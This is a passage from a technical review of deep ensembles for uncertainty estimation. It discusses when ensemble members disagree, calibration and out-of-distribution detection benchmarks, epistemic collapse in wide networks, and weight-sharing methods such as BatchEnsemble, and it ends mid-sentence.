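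Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, show the effect exactly in linear regression. With a penalty on large weights, the loss has a single minimum, so every random start leads to the same answer and a plain ensemble has no spread at all. Take one unknown coefficient with prior mean 0 and variance 1, and one observation of it, $y$, with noise of variance 1. The posterior has mean $y/2$ and variance 0.5. Now give each member its own noisy copy of the label, $y+z$, and a penalty that pulls the coefficient towards a random value $\tilde\theta$ instead of towards zero. If $z$ and $\tilde\theta$ both have variance 1, the member's solution is

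$$\hat\theta=\frac{(y+z)+\tilde\theta}{2}$$

Across members, this has mean $y/2$ and variance $(1+1)/4=0.5$, which is exactly the posterior. Without the label noise, the variance is only 0.25. In this example, doubling the variance of $\tilde\theta$ would bring it back to 0.5. But Dwaracherla and colleagues prove that when the data are much more informative about some combinations of coefficients than about others, no such adjustment can recover the posterior without distorting its mean. In their neural network experiments, on the testbed and on CIFAR-10, prior functions and noisy training data also did better than random starts alone.

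Osband and colleagues also tested whether the extra disagreement improves decisions. A learner repeatedly chose among up to 1,000 options with unknown rewards. Each time, it drew one ensemble member at random and took the option that member rated best. If the members agree too early, the learner stops trying options that might be better. Methods with a lower joint loss on the testbed earned more reward, while the loss for one input did not predict the reward.

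The experiment gave prior functions an advantage, because Osband and colleagues drew the functions from the same kind of random network that generated the data, so the ensemble started with the correct prior. In a real task, somebody has to choose the form and scale of the random functions, and the choice affects how much the ensemble members disagree. Training and test inputs also came from the same distribution, so the testbed measures uncertainty caused by scarce data more directly than uncertainty caused by distribution shift. The benefit of prior functions was largest with few training examples, when many test inputs lay far from any training input. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) likewise finds that ensembles need prior functions to do well on the testbed when data are scarce.

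### Simulated physical systems

Scientists also train networks to learn the equations for how a system changes over time. The network takes the current state, such as the numbers of predators and prey, and predicts how fast each quantity is changing. A computer then uses these rates to calculate later states. In the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, the two populations cycle along a closed loop that depends on where they start. Data from one loop therefore provide no direct evidence about states well inside or outside it. Because experimenters know the true equations, they can start the system from such a state and check the ensemble's predictions against the true outcome.

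Giampiccolo, Iacca and Marchetti (2026), in *A novel approach to quantify out-of-distribution uncertainty*, tested ensembles on this model, on a damped oscillator and on the chaotic Lorenz system. They found that independently trained members tended to behave alike in unfamiliar conditions, which made the ensembles prone to overconfidence. They then trained members to differ in chosen regions of the state space while limiting how much the fit to the training data could worsen. This made the uncertainty estimates more reliable, especially where plain ensembles had been overconfident. It also worked in a model of cell death with noisy data and only some of the quantities observed. However, somebody has to choose the regions where the members should differ.

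Engineering simulations provide known answers on a larger scale. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* uses networks to predict the results of aerodynamic and crash simulations. The same design and settings always give the same result, so none of the prediction error comes from randomness in the outcome. In one test, networks trained on the airflow around cars with a sloping rear had to predict it for saloons and estate cars. Another test used aircraft wing sections at angles outside the training range.

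The study compares deep ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout and a Gaussian process attached to a network's learned features. On the car data, all three methods generally gave higher uncertainty where their errors were larger. The Gaussian process's uncertainty grew around the rear of the unfamiliar car bodies, most strongly on the estate cars. But the ranking of the methods changed with the dataset and the criterion, so the study does not support a general conclusion about ensembles. Even the Gaussian process can miss a shift, because it measures distance between learned features, and that distance is zero if the network gives an unfamiliar car the same features as a familiar one.

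### From small tasks to large networks

The coloured drawings are an extreme case, because their cues coincide in every training example. Large collections of photographs usually contain some exceptions, such as a cow on a beach among thousands in fields. Each exception raises the loss of a network that relies on the background alone, so training favours using the animal as well, at least to some extent. A network may also combine many weak cues instead of relying on one strong cue. The weaker preferences in the face photographs suggest that separately trained networks may differ more on natural images than on drawings. But Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset did contain exceptions to the simple cue, and the networks still relied on it.

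Osband and colleagues consider 100 training examples plenty for a problem with two inputs because the examples cover most of the relevant space. A photograph has thousands of pixel values, and no dataset covers their combinations as thoroughly. An ensemble's behavior between two clusters on a line is therefore weak evidence of how much its members should disagree on a photograph of an unknown object. However, the joint loss on the two-input testbed predicted which methods would do well in the decision experiments, which used up to 50 inputs.

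Computing near-exact posteriors is infeasible for large networks. Izmailov and colleagues needed 60 million passes through a small dataset for a network that is tiny by current standards. They also had to leave out data augmentation, which is the common practice of training on randomly cropped or flipped copies of images, because it does not fit easily into the Bayesian formula. The ensemble they used for comparison was therefore trained differently from most deployed image classifiers. The ensemble members in these comparisons also started from separate random weights, whereas developers often build several large models from one pretrained network.

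## Measurements on ensembles of image classifiers

Many measurements of ensemble disagreement use image classifiers trained on standard benchmarks. Nobody knows the right uncertainty for an ordinary photograph, so researchers compare an ensemble's disagreement with its errors, with the uncertainty of its individual members, or with the performance of a single larger network.

These tests use two kinds of unfamiliar image, and how much the ensemble members should disagree depends on the kind. An altered image, such as a dog in fog, shows a known class under new conditions and still has a correct label. Members that recognise the dog through the fog should agree. If the fog hides the dog completely, each member should spread its probability over many classes, which again produces little disagreement. For an image of a new class, such as a tissue sample shown to a classifier of everyday objects,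 none of the available labels is correct. Any confident answer is therefore wrong, and disagreement between members is one way to detect the error.

### Separate starts and variations on one solution

Deep ensembles performed well from the beginning, but it was unclear why random starting weights alone produced useful diversity. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) tested the explanation that the training loss has many separate low regions, each corresponding to a different function. On this account, networks with separate random starts end up in different regions, whereas most practical approximations to the posterior explore the region around a single trained network.

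To test this, they trained three convolutional networks (the standard design for images at the time) on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. They then made variations of each trained network in four ways. The first moved its weights in a random direction, and the second switched off random units with dropout. The other two drew new weights from a bell curve fitted to the weights from the last steps of training, with the weights varying either independently or together. The variations could lie far from the original network in weight space but still made similar predictions. Networks trained from separate starts made much more varied predictions.

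Less accurate networks can disagree more, so Fort and colleagues divided the disagreement rate by the error rate. Networks trained from separate starts combined accuracy and diversity better than those produced by any of the four kinds of variation. The advantage was larger on harder datasets and with more powerful networks. Random starting weights also contributed more diversity than the random order of the training examples.

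Fort and colleagues also calculated how often two networks would disagree if their errors were unrelated. For two networks with accuracy $a$ on a problem with $C$ classes, the rate is

$$d=2a(1-a)+(1-a)^2\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

The first term covers images that only one network gets right, and the second covers images that both get wrong but label differently. Two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes would disagree on 18.9% of images. Networks trained from separate starts stayed below this limit, as did the 50 ImageNet networks of D'Amour and colleagues.

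The differences between methods were also large on images of new classes. Fort and colleagues ran networks trained on CIFAR-10 on pictures of house numbers and measured how far the members' predictions diverged from their average. The result was 0.384 for separate starts, 0.155 for random directions, 0.153 for snapshots from one training run and 0.034 for independently varying weights. (The paper's formula adds up the members' KL divergences instead of averaging them, so these values are not comparable with the mutual information values given earlier.)

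These results explain why deep ensembles produce more disagreement than alternatives that need less compute, and Gillis and Trappenberg still accept the explanation in their 2026 survey. The results don't show that the members disagree enough. Fort and colleagues themselves suggested looking for methods that increase disagreement, for example by explicitly decorrelating the members.

### Calibration as images degrade

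*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), a large benchmark from the same year, did much to establish deep ensembles as the standard. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared ensembles of ten networks with other methods on images, text, advertising clicks and DNA sequences. They distorted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, such as blur and fog, at five intensities each. The table shows the expected calibration error over the resulting 80 versions of each test set.

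| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling divides a network's scores by a constant chosen to give good calibration on held-out familiar images. It worked well on mild distortions, but the same constant left the network overconfident on stronger ones. The ensemble's advantage was largest where calibration was worst. The ensemble also had the highest accuracy on distorted images, and five members gave most of the benefit.

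Other methods beat ensembles in some tests. Mean-field variational inference did better on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, and dropout had a better Brier score on the advertising data once random values had replaced more than 60% of the categorical entries. Even the best method could be badly overconfident. In the DNA test, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria and tested them on data that also included sequences from 60 other classes. The ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of its predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct.

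All of these measures use the ensemble's averaged prediction, so they cannot show whether disagreement between members caused the improvement. When Ovadia and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 classifiers on images of house numbers, temperature scaling gave the highest entropy, even though it uses only one network and therefore involves no disagreement.

They checked whether ensembles were better calibrated simply because ten networks have more weights than one. They doubled the number of filters (the pattern detectors in a convolutional layer) in a single CIFAR-10 network. On medium and strong distortions, the larger network was neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the original, which suggested that the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from having more weights.

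### Disagreement at a fixed level of member uncertainty

Abe and colleagues tested the role of disagreement directly. Ensembles were already known to disagree more on shifted data, but this could happen simply because shifted data contain more hard images. For example, if 80% of familiar images are easy, with a variance of 0.01 across members, and 20% are hard, with a variance of 0.10, the average variance is 0.028. If half of the shifted images are hard, the average almost doubles to 0.055, even though the members disagree no more about a hard shifted image than about a hard familiar one.

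If disagreement is a separate signal of unfamiliarity, it should be higher on shifted images even when the individual members are equally uncertain. Abe and colleagues therefore used the decomposition into diversity and member uncertainty described earlier to compare images with the same average member uncertainty. They trained ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with five random seeds each. The shifted images all belonged to known classes. Some came from new test sets collected in the same way as the originals, others came from a different source, and the rest were artificially distorted.

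As expected, the ensembles had a higher variance on shifted images overall. At a given level of member uncertainty, however, the variance was almost the same on familiar and shifted images, differing by about 1% in the main examples. Mutual information gave the same result. A few combinations of network and artificial distortion, such as one architecture under the strongest random noise, showed sizeable differences. These differences had no consistent pattern, and many were not statistically significant.

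An exact Bayesian model can behave quite differently. Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to 25 points between 0 and 5, with noise that varied by position. Between −5 and 0, where there were no data, the posterior variance was much higher than among training points with the same level of noise.

A two-class classifier shows how disagreement can depend on member uncertainty alone. Suppose the members' scores for an image vary around a common value with standard deviation $s$. A small change in the score changes the probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times as much, so for small $s$ the variance summed over both classes is

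$$V\approx 2p^2(1-p)^2s^2=\tfrac12 s^2U^2,\qquad U=2p(1-p)$$

With $s=0.5$, the variance is 0.031 at a probability of 0.5, 0.004 at 0.9 and 0.00005 at 0.99. If $s$ is the same everywhere, images with equal member uncertainty $U$ have equal variance, whether or not they are familiar. Disagreement then rises under shift only because the members' own uncertainty rises. If the ensemble responded to a lack of training data as the Gaussian process does, $s$ itself would grow.

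Abe and colleagues' result undermines the common practice of treating extra disagreement on shifted images as separate evidence of epistemic uncertainty. It is still consistent with ensembles detecting shift, because both parts of their total uncertainty rose. Diversity also remains useful, since it gives the ensemble a better Brier score than its average member. The test cannot establish that the members disagree too little, because a shifted photograph of a recognisable dog may not warrant more disagreement than a familiar photograph that is equally hard to classify.

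### Ensembles and larger networks

Abe and colleagues then asked whether the improvement from ensembling a network differs from the improvement from enlarging it. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. Both were about 94.3% accurate on CIFAR-10 and about 86% accurate on a newer test set of the same classes. For each image, they measured how much each improved on the Brier score of a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the newer one.

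Some correlation is inevitable because both improvements are measured from the same single network, and other models have more room to improve on images that this network gets badly wrong. Abe and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of ensembles and pairs of single networks with similar performance. The improvements from an ensemble and a wider network were about as similar as those from two ensembles or two single networks. Diversity on an image thus largely indicates how much a larger network would improve there, which Abe and colleagues had not expected. Dern and colleagues later derived a similar link between variance and capacity for random-feature models.

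Ensembles and single networks were also equivalent in robustness. Across 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, performance on the original test set largely predicted performance on the shifted one. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks in accuracy, log loss and Brier score, so their advantage on shifted data was about what their advantage on the original test set would predict. Combining four different architectures did not change this.

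Expected calibration error was an exception. A single network's calibration error on familiar images was a poor predictor of its error on shifted ones, and on one shifted version of CIFAR-10 the ensembles had some advantage over single networks. This partly reconciles the results with those of Ovadia and colleagues, who relied heavily on the same measure. Ovadia and colleagues also tested a network with twice as many filters, but it was no more accurate on strongly distorted images than the original, so it did not match the ensemble's performance. Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks that performed equally well, and acknowledge that such networks are not always easy to train. Gillis and Trappenberg cite Abe and colleagues' work as a caution against treating ensembles as the gold standard.

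### Images of new classes

Abe and colleagues tested only known classes, which leaves open whether disagreement helps detect objects that a classifier has never learned. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this with an ensemble of five ResNet-50 networks. The familiar images came from ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The unfamiliar images came from nine datasets that share no classes with it, including everyday objects, wild species, surface textures, medical images and random noise.

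The table gives averages over the nine collections and the result for iNaturalist, the collection of wild species. Lower FPR@95 is better.

| Score | Networks | AUROC | FPR@95 | FPR@95, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 85.98% | 62.12% | 59.22% |
| Energy | 1 | 88.56% | 47.71% | 46.18% |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 5 | 88.21% | 57.97% | 57.19% |
| Average entropy of the members | 5 | 88.07% | 57.48% | 52.31% |
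| Mutual information | 5 | 83.46% | 78.84% | 90.05% |
| Average energy of the members | 5 | 90.16% | 43.38% | 40.14% |

Mutual information, the only score in the table that measures only disagreement, did worse than the entropy of a single network. The average entropy of the members, which ignores disagreement, did about as well as the entropy of the average prediction, which includes it.

Mutual information is high only when members make different predictions with some confidence. On most of the unfamiliar images, the members were individually unsure, so average entropy detected these images but mutual information often did not. For example, if all five members spread their probability evenly over the same five classes for an unfamiliar image, the average entropy is 1.61 nats and the mutual information is zero. Suppose that for a familiar but difficult image, three members give 95% to one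 class and 5% to another, and the other two members do the reverse. The average entropy is then only 0.20 nats but the mutual information is 0.48 nats, so a detector based on mutual information would flag this image and accept the unfamiliar one.

Xia and Bouganis argue that high average uncertainty makes it difficult for an ensemble to be diverse. With 200 classes, this tends to be true but isn't mathematically necessary. If each of five members spread its probability over ten classes, and no two members shared a class, their mutual information would still reach its maximum of 1.61. The low values they measured mean that the members spread their probability over the classes in similar ways.

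Mutual information was about the same for familiar and unfamiliar images with the same average entropy, except that it was slightly higher for textures. This closely matches what Abe and colleagues found with known classes. Mutual information also varied much less from image to image than average entropy did, so it had little influence on the sum of the two.

ImageNet-O was the exception, and mutual information did best on it. Its creators selected images of new classes on which a trained ResNet made confident predictions, which puts detectors based on a single network's confidence at a disadvantage. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the ensemble members were individually more confident on these images, which made their disagreements visible. They point to a similar result in machine translation, where disagreement was useful for detecting when models confidently copied unfamiliar input instead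 of translating it. Disagreement may therefore be most useful for detecting errors that other scores miss.

Xia and Bouganis explain why ensembles still outperform single networks by treating each member as a separate detector of unfamiliar images. In their account, diversity helps because the detectors make some of their mistakes on different images, so averaging their scores cancels part of the error. The amount of disagreement on any one image is still a poor measure of whether that image is unfamiliar.

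The explanation implies that a better score for single networks should also be a better score to average, so they tried energy. If $v_k$ is a network's score for class $k$ before conversion to probabilities, the energy is

$$E=-\log\sum_k e^{v_k}$$

Scores of 10 and 0 give the same probabilities as scores of 2 and −8, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. The energies, however, are about −10 and −2 respectively. Energy therefore keeps information about the overall level of the scores that is lost in the probabilities. Replacing entropy with energy reduced the average FPR@95 by about 14 percentage points, while using five networks instead of one reduced it by 4 or 5. But energy did worse on new classes that closely resembled the familiar ones, where averaged entropy had an AUROC of 79.75% and averaged energy 77.60%.

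The poor results for mutual information do not by themselves show that ensembles need more disagreement. A detector based on it can fail because all members make similarly uncertain predictions on unfamiliar images, or because they make confident but conflicting predictions on too many familiar ones. In the first case, the members' uncertainty is already a warning to the user. More disagreement would help most on images where all members make confident, wrong predictions.

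Disagreement can also work well on simpler images, as it did for D'Angelo and Fortuin's ensembles trained on pictures of clothing.

### Shared errors across architectures

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, investigated whether networks misclassify the same images. They tested 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, along with human volunteers, on altered pictures of everyday objects. The pictures were line drawings, silhouettes, or images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

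They measured error consistency, which runs from 0 for chance overlap to 1 for identical errors. In all three tests, the networks were more consistent with one another than people were. The highest value was 0.793, between an 18-layer ResNet and a 121-layer network of a different family. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the average was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and a ResNet-50.

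Geirhos and colleagues conclude that ensembles of convolutional networks may be less effective than one would like. They compared different architectures rather than different seeds of one architecture, so the evidence on deep ensembles is indirect. It suggests that mixing architectures adds less diversity than one would expect from their designs, which fits Abe and colleagues' results for mixed ensembles. The pictures with conflicting cues resemble the blue square described earlier. Geirhos and colleagues count the shape as the correct answer, so networks that all follow texture are all wrong on the same pictures.

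Error consistency can overstate how similar the predictions are, because it counts two wrong answers as consistent even if they differ. For example, if two networks are each 54% accurate, the average for networks on the silhouettes, and their error consistency is 0.7, then exactly one is right on 15% of the images and both are wrong on 39%. They could therefore give different labels to anywhere from 15% to 53% of the images.

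### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

If the uncertainty of an ensemble's members largely determines how much they disagree, the ensemble cannot easily separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested whether 19 methods separate the two on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For the twelve methods that produce a range of predictions for each image, including deep ensembles, they compared mutual information, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty, with average entropy, the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

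The two estimates ranked the images in much the same order. Their rank correlation on ImageNet was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet, so networks have also had less training on them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this could account for a correlation of at most 0.45.

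The two estimates can be only weakly correlated on this dataset, as a different pair of scores shows. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the uncertainty of an ordinary network. They were also unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about the label, the reference for aleatoric uncertainty.

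The benchmark also tests whether methods can detect distorted images, using equal numbers of ordinary ImageNet photographs and mildly distorted copies. The most effective score computed from a method's predictions was often not based on disagreement. Among the methods that produce a range of predictions, the best was a shallow ensemble, in which several output layers share one network. When Mucsányi and colleagues used its estimate of epistemic uncertainty instead of its best score, it performed only as well as an ordinary single network. The Mahalanobis method came first overall, but it had been trained on distortions of the same strength, and its advantage disappeared when the strength increased by one level.

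This test is a weak basis for judging disagreement, because the distorted images still show known classes and many remain recognisable. All the methods also started from a pretrained ResNet-50, which may have made the ensemble members more similar than networks with separate random initialisations. Mucsányi and colleagues add that the networks were trained to convergence on a large dataset. With fewer examples, epistemic uncertainty would make up more of the total and might be easier to distinguish.

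The benchmark also gives reason for caution about conclusions from small datasets. For nine of the 13 tasks, the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 differed substantially from the ranking on ImageNet. When distortions reduced accuracy on ImageNet to below 25%, uncertainty estimates distinguished right from wrong predictions almost as well as before, but on CIFAR-10 they deteriorated along with accuracy.

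### Transformers and large pretrained models

Most of these results come from convolutional networks, but many current systems use transformers pretrained on very large image collections. Recent evidence on whether the same pattern holds for these transformers is mixed.

In image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that epistemic estimates were much smaller than aleatoric ones for nearly all models. The gap was smaller for ensembles, which were also the best at detecting unfamiliar images. The paper suggests that the members produced by dropout and similar methods are less diverse because they all come from one training run. This explanation agrees with Fort and colleagues' findings.

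The clearest contrary result comes from *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues, 2026), which used pretrained vision transformers. A deep ensemble's mutual information was 3.2 times as high on CIFAR-10, which has unfamiliar classes, as on CIFAR-100, the familiar data. Unlike Xia and Bouganis, Turkoglu and colleagues consider mutual information the more informative score for detecting unfamiliar images.

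A higher average does not guarantee good detection. If mutual information were 23 times as high on a tenth of the unfamiliar images and no higher on the rest, the average would also be 3.2 times as high, but a detector would miss most of the unfamiliar images. The two studies also differ in architecture, pretraining and datasets, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrast. One possible explanation is overconfidence, which Turkoglu and colleagues describe as common in large pretrained models. If each member is confident about unfamiliar images, as on ImageNet-O, mutual information can reveal disagreements that average entropy does not.

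## Ensembles whose members make nearly the same predictions

The image classifiers described so far made overlapping errors but still disagreed on many images. In some ensembles, the members make almost identical predictions, even on inputs for which the training data do not settle the answer. Researchers have reported this effect, called epistemic collapse, for very wide networks, for members that share most of their weights, and for networks that process graphs.

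Detecting unfamiliar inputs depends only on how the disagreement score ranks inputs, so scores near zero can still work. They cause problems when they shrink more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, or when someone relies on their size, for instance to draw error bars.

### What averaging does to disagreement

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Andreas Kirsch starts with a case where the cause of the agreement is certain. He divides many trained networks into groups and treats each group's average prediction as one member of a new ensemble. As the groups grow, every average approaches the mean prediction of all networks that the training procedure could produce, so disagreement between the groups approaches zero.

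Suppose that on some input with two possible classes, each network is equally likely to give class 1 a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. The mutual information in a large ensemble of such networks is 0.368 nats. Averages over groups of 16 networks have a standard deviation of only 0.1 around 0.5, so the mutual information between groups is about 0.02. The training data have not become any more informative. The missing 0.35 is now disagreement inside the groups, as an exact identity shows:

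$$I_{\text{all networks}}=I_{\text{between groups}}+I_{\text{within groups}}$$

Kirsch divided 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 into progressively larger groups, from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, the mutual information on images of house numbers concentrated at lower values, and mutual information became slightly worse at distinguishing these images from CIFAR-10 images. Kirsch considers this drop in performance large enough to cancel its advantage over simpler scores such as entropy. Regrouping does not change the average prediction of all 24 networks, so the ensemble's answers and the entropy of that average stayed the same. Some of the drop may come from having fewer groups, because two groups give a much noisier estimate of disagreement than 24.

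The same collapse occurred when small networks fitted four points from a sine curve. It also occurred with random forests that each averaged up to 64 decision trees, so it is not specific to neural networks.

### Wide networks as hidden ensembles

Kirsch hypothesizes that a single wide network already contains an ensemble. Each unit adds up signals from many units in the layer below, and many image classifiers also average their features over all positions in the image. If these parts behave like separate small models, the network's output is an average over them, and an ensemble of wide networks is an ensemble of ensembles.

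Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits to look for the effect. The narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the widest had 128 times as many in each layer. The table shows how disagreement among the networks changed with width, on digits and on pictures of clothing, and how well two scores separated the clothing from the digits.

| Width | Accuracy, digits | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, entropy |
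|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 82.4% | 83.3% |
| ×4 | 98.6% | 0.023 | 0.192 | 84.0% | 84.5% |
| ×32 | 98.7% | 0.011 | 0.110 | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| ×128 | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 84.8% | 85.1% |

Detection improved slightly even though disagreement on clothing fell by half. Disagreement on digits fell by about three quarters, so the ratio of clothing disagreement to digit disagreement rose from about 6 to about 11. The collapse reduced disagreement without making it less useful for ranking inputs.

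The results are less reassuring for someone who uses the probabilities themselves. Average entropy was higher on clothing than on digits by 0.48 for the narrowest networks and by 0.28 for the widest. The wide ensembles' average predictions were therefore probably more confident about clothing than the narrow ensembles' were, even though no digit is correct for clothing. If a developer chose a threshold on narrow networks and kept it for wide ones, it would also let more clothing through.

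Ensemble members can disagree less because they have improved. In an informal note from March 2021, Kirsch considered members that improve on unfamiliar inputs by making predictions closer to uniform. Their predictions would become more alike, so their mutual information would fall. The wide networks trained on digits don't fit this description, because their total entropy on images of clothing seems to have fallen too.

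Disagreement on clothing also stopped falling at 32 times the original width. In the infinite-width theory described earlier, each member keeps part of the random function it started from, contrary to Kirsch's statement that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function. Under that theory, disagreement should level off above zero, although the theory assumes a different loss from the one in this experiment.

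### Trying to recover the hidden spread

If a wide network contains an ensemble, it should be possible to extract it. Kirsch took a single digit classifier 64 times as wide as the original and trained ten masks, each of which keeps some rows and columns of every weight matrix and removes the rest. The weights stayed fixed, and the training rewarded masks that differed from one another and still classified the digits well.

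The ten extracted networks had a mutual information of 0.086 on clothing, against 0.114 for ten separately trained networks of the full width. Kirsch counts this as recovering much of the uncertainty, and it is a lot to get from one network. But the extraction did not undo the collapse, because 0.114 is itself the collapsed value, and separately trained networks of four times the original width reached 0.192. The extraction also did not improve detection. The entropy of the extracted ensemble's average prediction had an AUROC of 83.8%, slightly below the intact network's 84.3%.

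The masks are also weak evidence that the network already contained an ensemble before they were trained. Their training explicitly rewarded variety, so it may have created differences that play no part in how the intact network works. Kirsch accepts that the results are consistent with the hypothesis but do not prove it.

A second method needs no additional training. Kirsch removed the final averaging over image positions from four pretrained ImageNet classifiers, so that each region of a photograph gave its own prediction, and treated the regions as ensemble members. On a newer ImageNet test set, disagreement between regions sometimes predicted errors better than the original network's entropy did, but the result varied with the architecture, the number of regions and the rescaling of confidence. Regions can also disagree because they show different things, such as a dog and a lawn, and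 this disagreement is little evidence of what the training data left undetermined.

### When the training set is small

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, independently found the effect of width and also varied the amount of training data. In ensembles of ten simple networks trained on digits, disagreement fell with more data, as they expected, but it also fell with more weights. They had expected more weights to raise it, because a larger model can fit the same data in more ways. The "hole" of the title is the unusually low disagreement they found on CIFAR-10 among large networks trained on few images, where they had expected the most.

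The expectation that uncertainty grows with the number of weights is open to question. As networks widen, the random functions they start from approach a fixed Gaussian process, so even exact Bayesian uncertainty need not keep growing. The expectation that uncertainty shrinks with more data is much safer, and large networks trained on few images violated it. In a separate test with ResNet-18 networks, disagreement on test images rose as the training set grew to about a thousand images. With small training sets, disagreement also did not distinguish wrong predictions from right ones.

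Fellaji and Pennerath used disagreement between ensemble members to distinguish unfamiliar images of house numbers from the CIFAR-10 images the networks had learned. For large networks trained on little data, the AUROC was below 50% because the members disagreed less about the house numbers than about the CIFAR-10 images. Small networks trained on a lot of data failed in the same way, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Large networks trained on a lot of data detected the house numbers well. When the networks had learned digits and the unfamiliar images showed clothing, the members disagreed more about the clothing for every combination of network size and amount of data.

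Averaging inside wide networks does not obviously explain why a small training set should matter so much. Another possible cause is that every network made the same number of passes through its data, so networks trained on few images also received few weight updates. The predictions of each ensemble member may then have remained uncertain, which would limit how high mutual information can go. Fellaji and Pennerath write that an explanation has to consider both kinds of uncertainty together.

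### Members that share a weight matrix

Storing several full networks is expensive, so some methods let the members share weights. BatchEnsemble, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps one weight matrix $W$ per layer and gives each member $i$ two short vectors, $r_i$ and $s_i$. The member's own matrix is

$$W_i=W\circ r_i s_i^{\top}$$

which multiplies the weight in row $a$ and column $b$ by $r_i(a)\,s_i(b)$. Each member thus rescales the inputs and outputs of every layer. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks need about 1,049,000 weights, while a BatchEnsemble with four members needs about 266,000.

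*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compares BatchEnsemble with other methods on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 networks and four members or four dropout samples. The distorted images are CIFAR-10 test images at the highest of five distortion intensities. The AUROC measures how well the highest probability in the average prediction detects images of house numbers.

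| Method | Mutual information, ordinary | Mutual information, distorted | Mutual information, house numbers | Calibration error, distorted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | – | – | 32.3% | 89.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 | 25.1% | 88.4% |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 30.8% | 88.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 | 20.6% | 92.4% |

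BatchEnsemble's members barely disagreed, and the method did little better than a single network on any test. Averaging can correct overconfidence only if the members differ, so the low disagreement removed most of the benefit of using an ensemble. However, more disagreement was not enough to improve detection. On house numbers, the dropout samples disagreed twelve times as much as BatchEnsemble's members, but their AUROC was no higher.

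BatchEnsemble's members probably make nearly the same predictions because their weights can differ only in limited ways. In a two-by-two matrix, for instance, a member cannot double one weight and leave the other three unchanged, because the multipliers of the two columns must have the same ratio in every row. Zamyatin and colleagues prove that the weights available to BatchEnsemble make up a vanishingly small part of those available to separate networks.

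This design still allows the members to predict differently. For example, the vectors could switch off three quarters of the hidden units for each of four members, leaving each member a different quarter, which would produce four separate, narrower networks. But the ordinary training loss does not reward this diversity. In a small network trained on digits, Zamyatin and colleagues found that the members' weights pointed in almost the same direction and that the members rarely predicted different labels, even for images of clothing.

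Applying the multipliers inside each convolution filter instead of to whole channels raised mutual information to 0.043 and AUROC to 91.1% on house numbers. But most of the added entropy came from the members' own uncertainty, and accuracy on distorted images dropped from 54.7% to 52.1%.

Wen and colleagues had reported better results for BatchEnsemble, using larger networks and 250 to 375 passes through the data instead of 75. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to scale. Wen and colleagues did not measure disagreement between members, so the members of larger BatchEnsembles may still differ more.

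### Several heads on one backbone

Members can share even more if a developer trains one backbone, freezes it, and places several small heads on its features. A single pass through the backbone then yields many predictions. All the heads receive the same features and labels. If each head is a single linear layer, its loss has no separate local minima for different random starts to reach, so ordinary training moves the heads towards the same solution.

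*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tried to make the heads differ by adding a penalty that pushes their weight vectors towards right angles. The penalty made the weights very different but left the predictions alike. Two heads can have nearly perpendicular weights and identical predictions, because adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes all the class scores by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

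Their remedy acts on what the heads compute. Each head first turns the shared features into a short list of $D$ numbers and then turns those into class scores. For a batch of $N$ training images and $K$ heads, let $Z$ be the matrix of all these numbers, with the mean of each column subtracted. The penalty is

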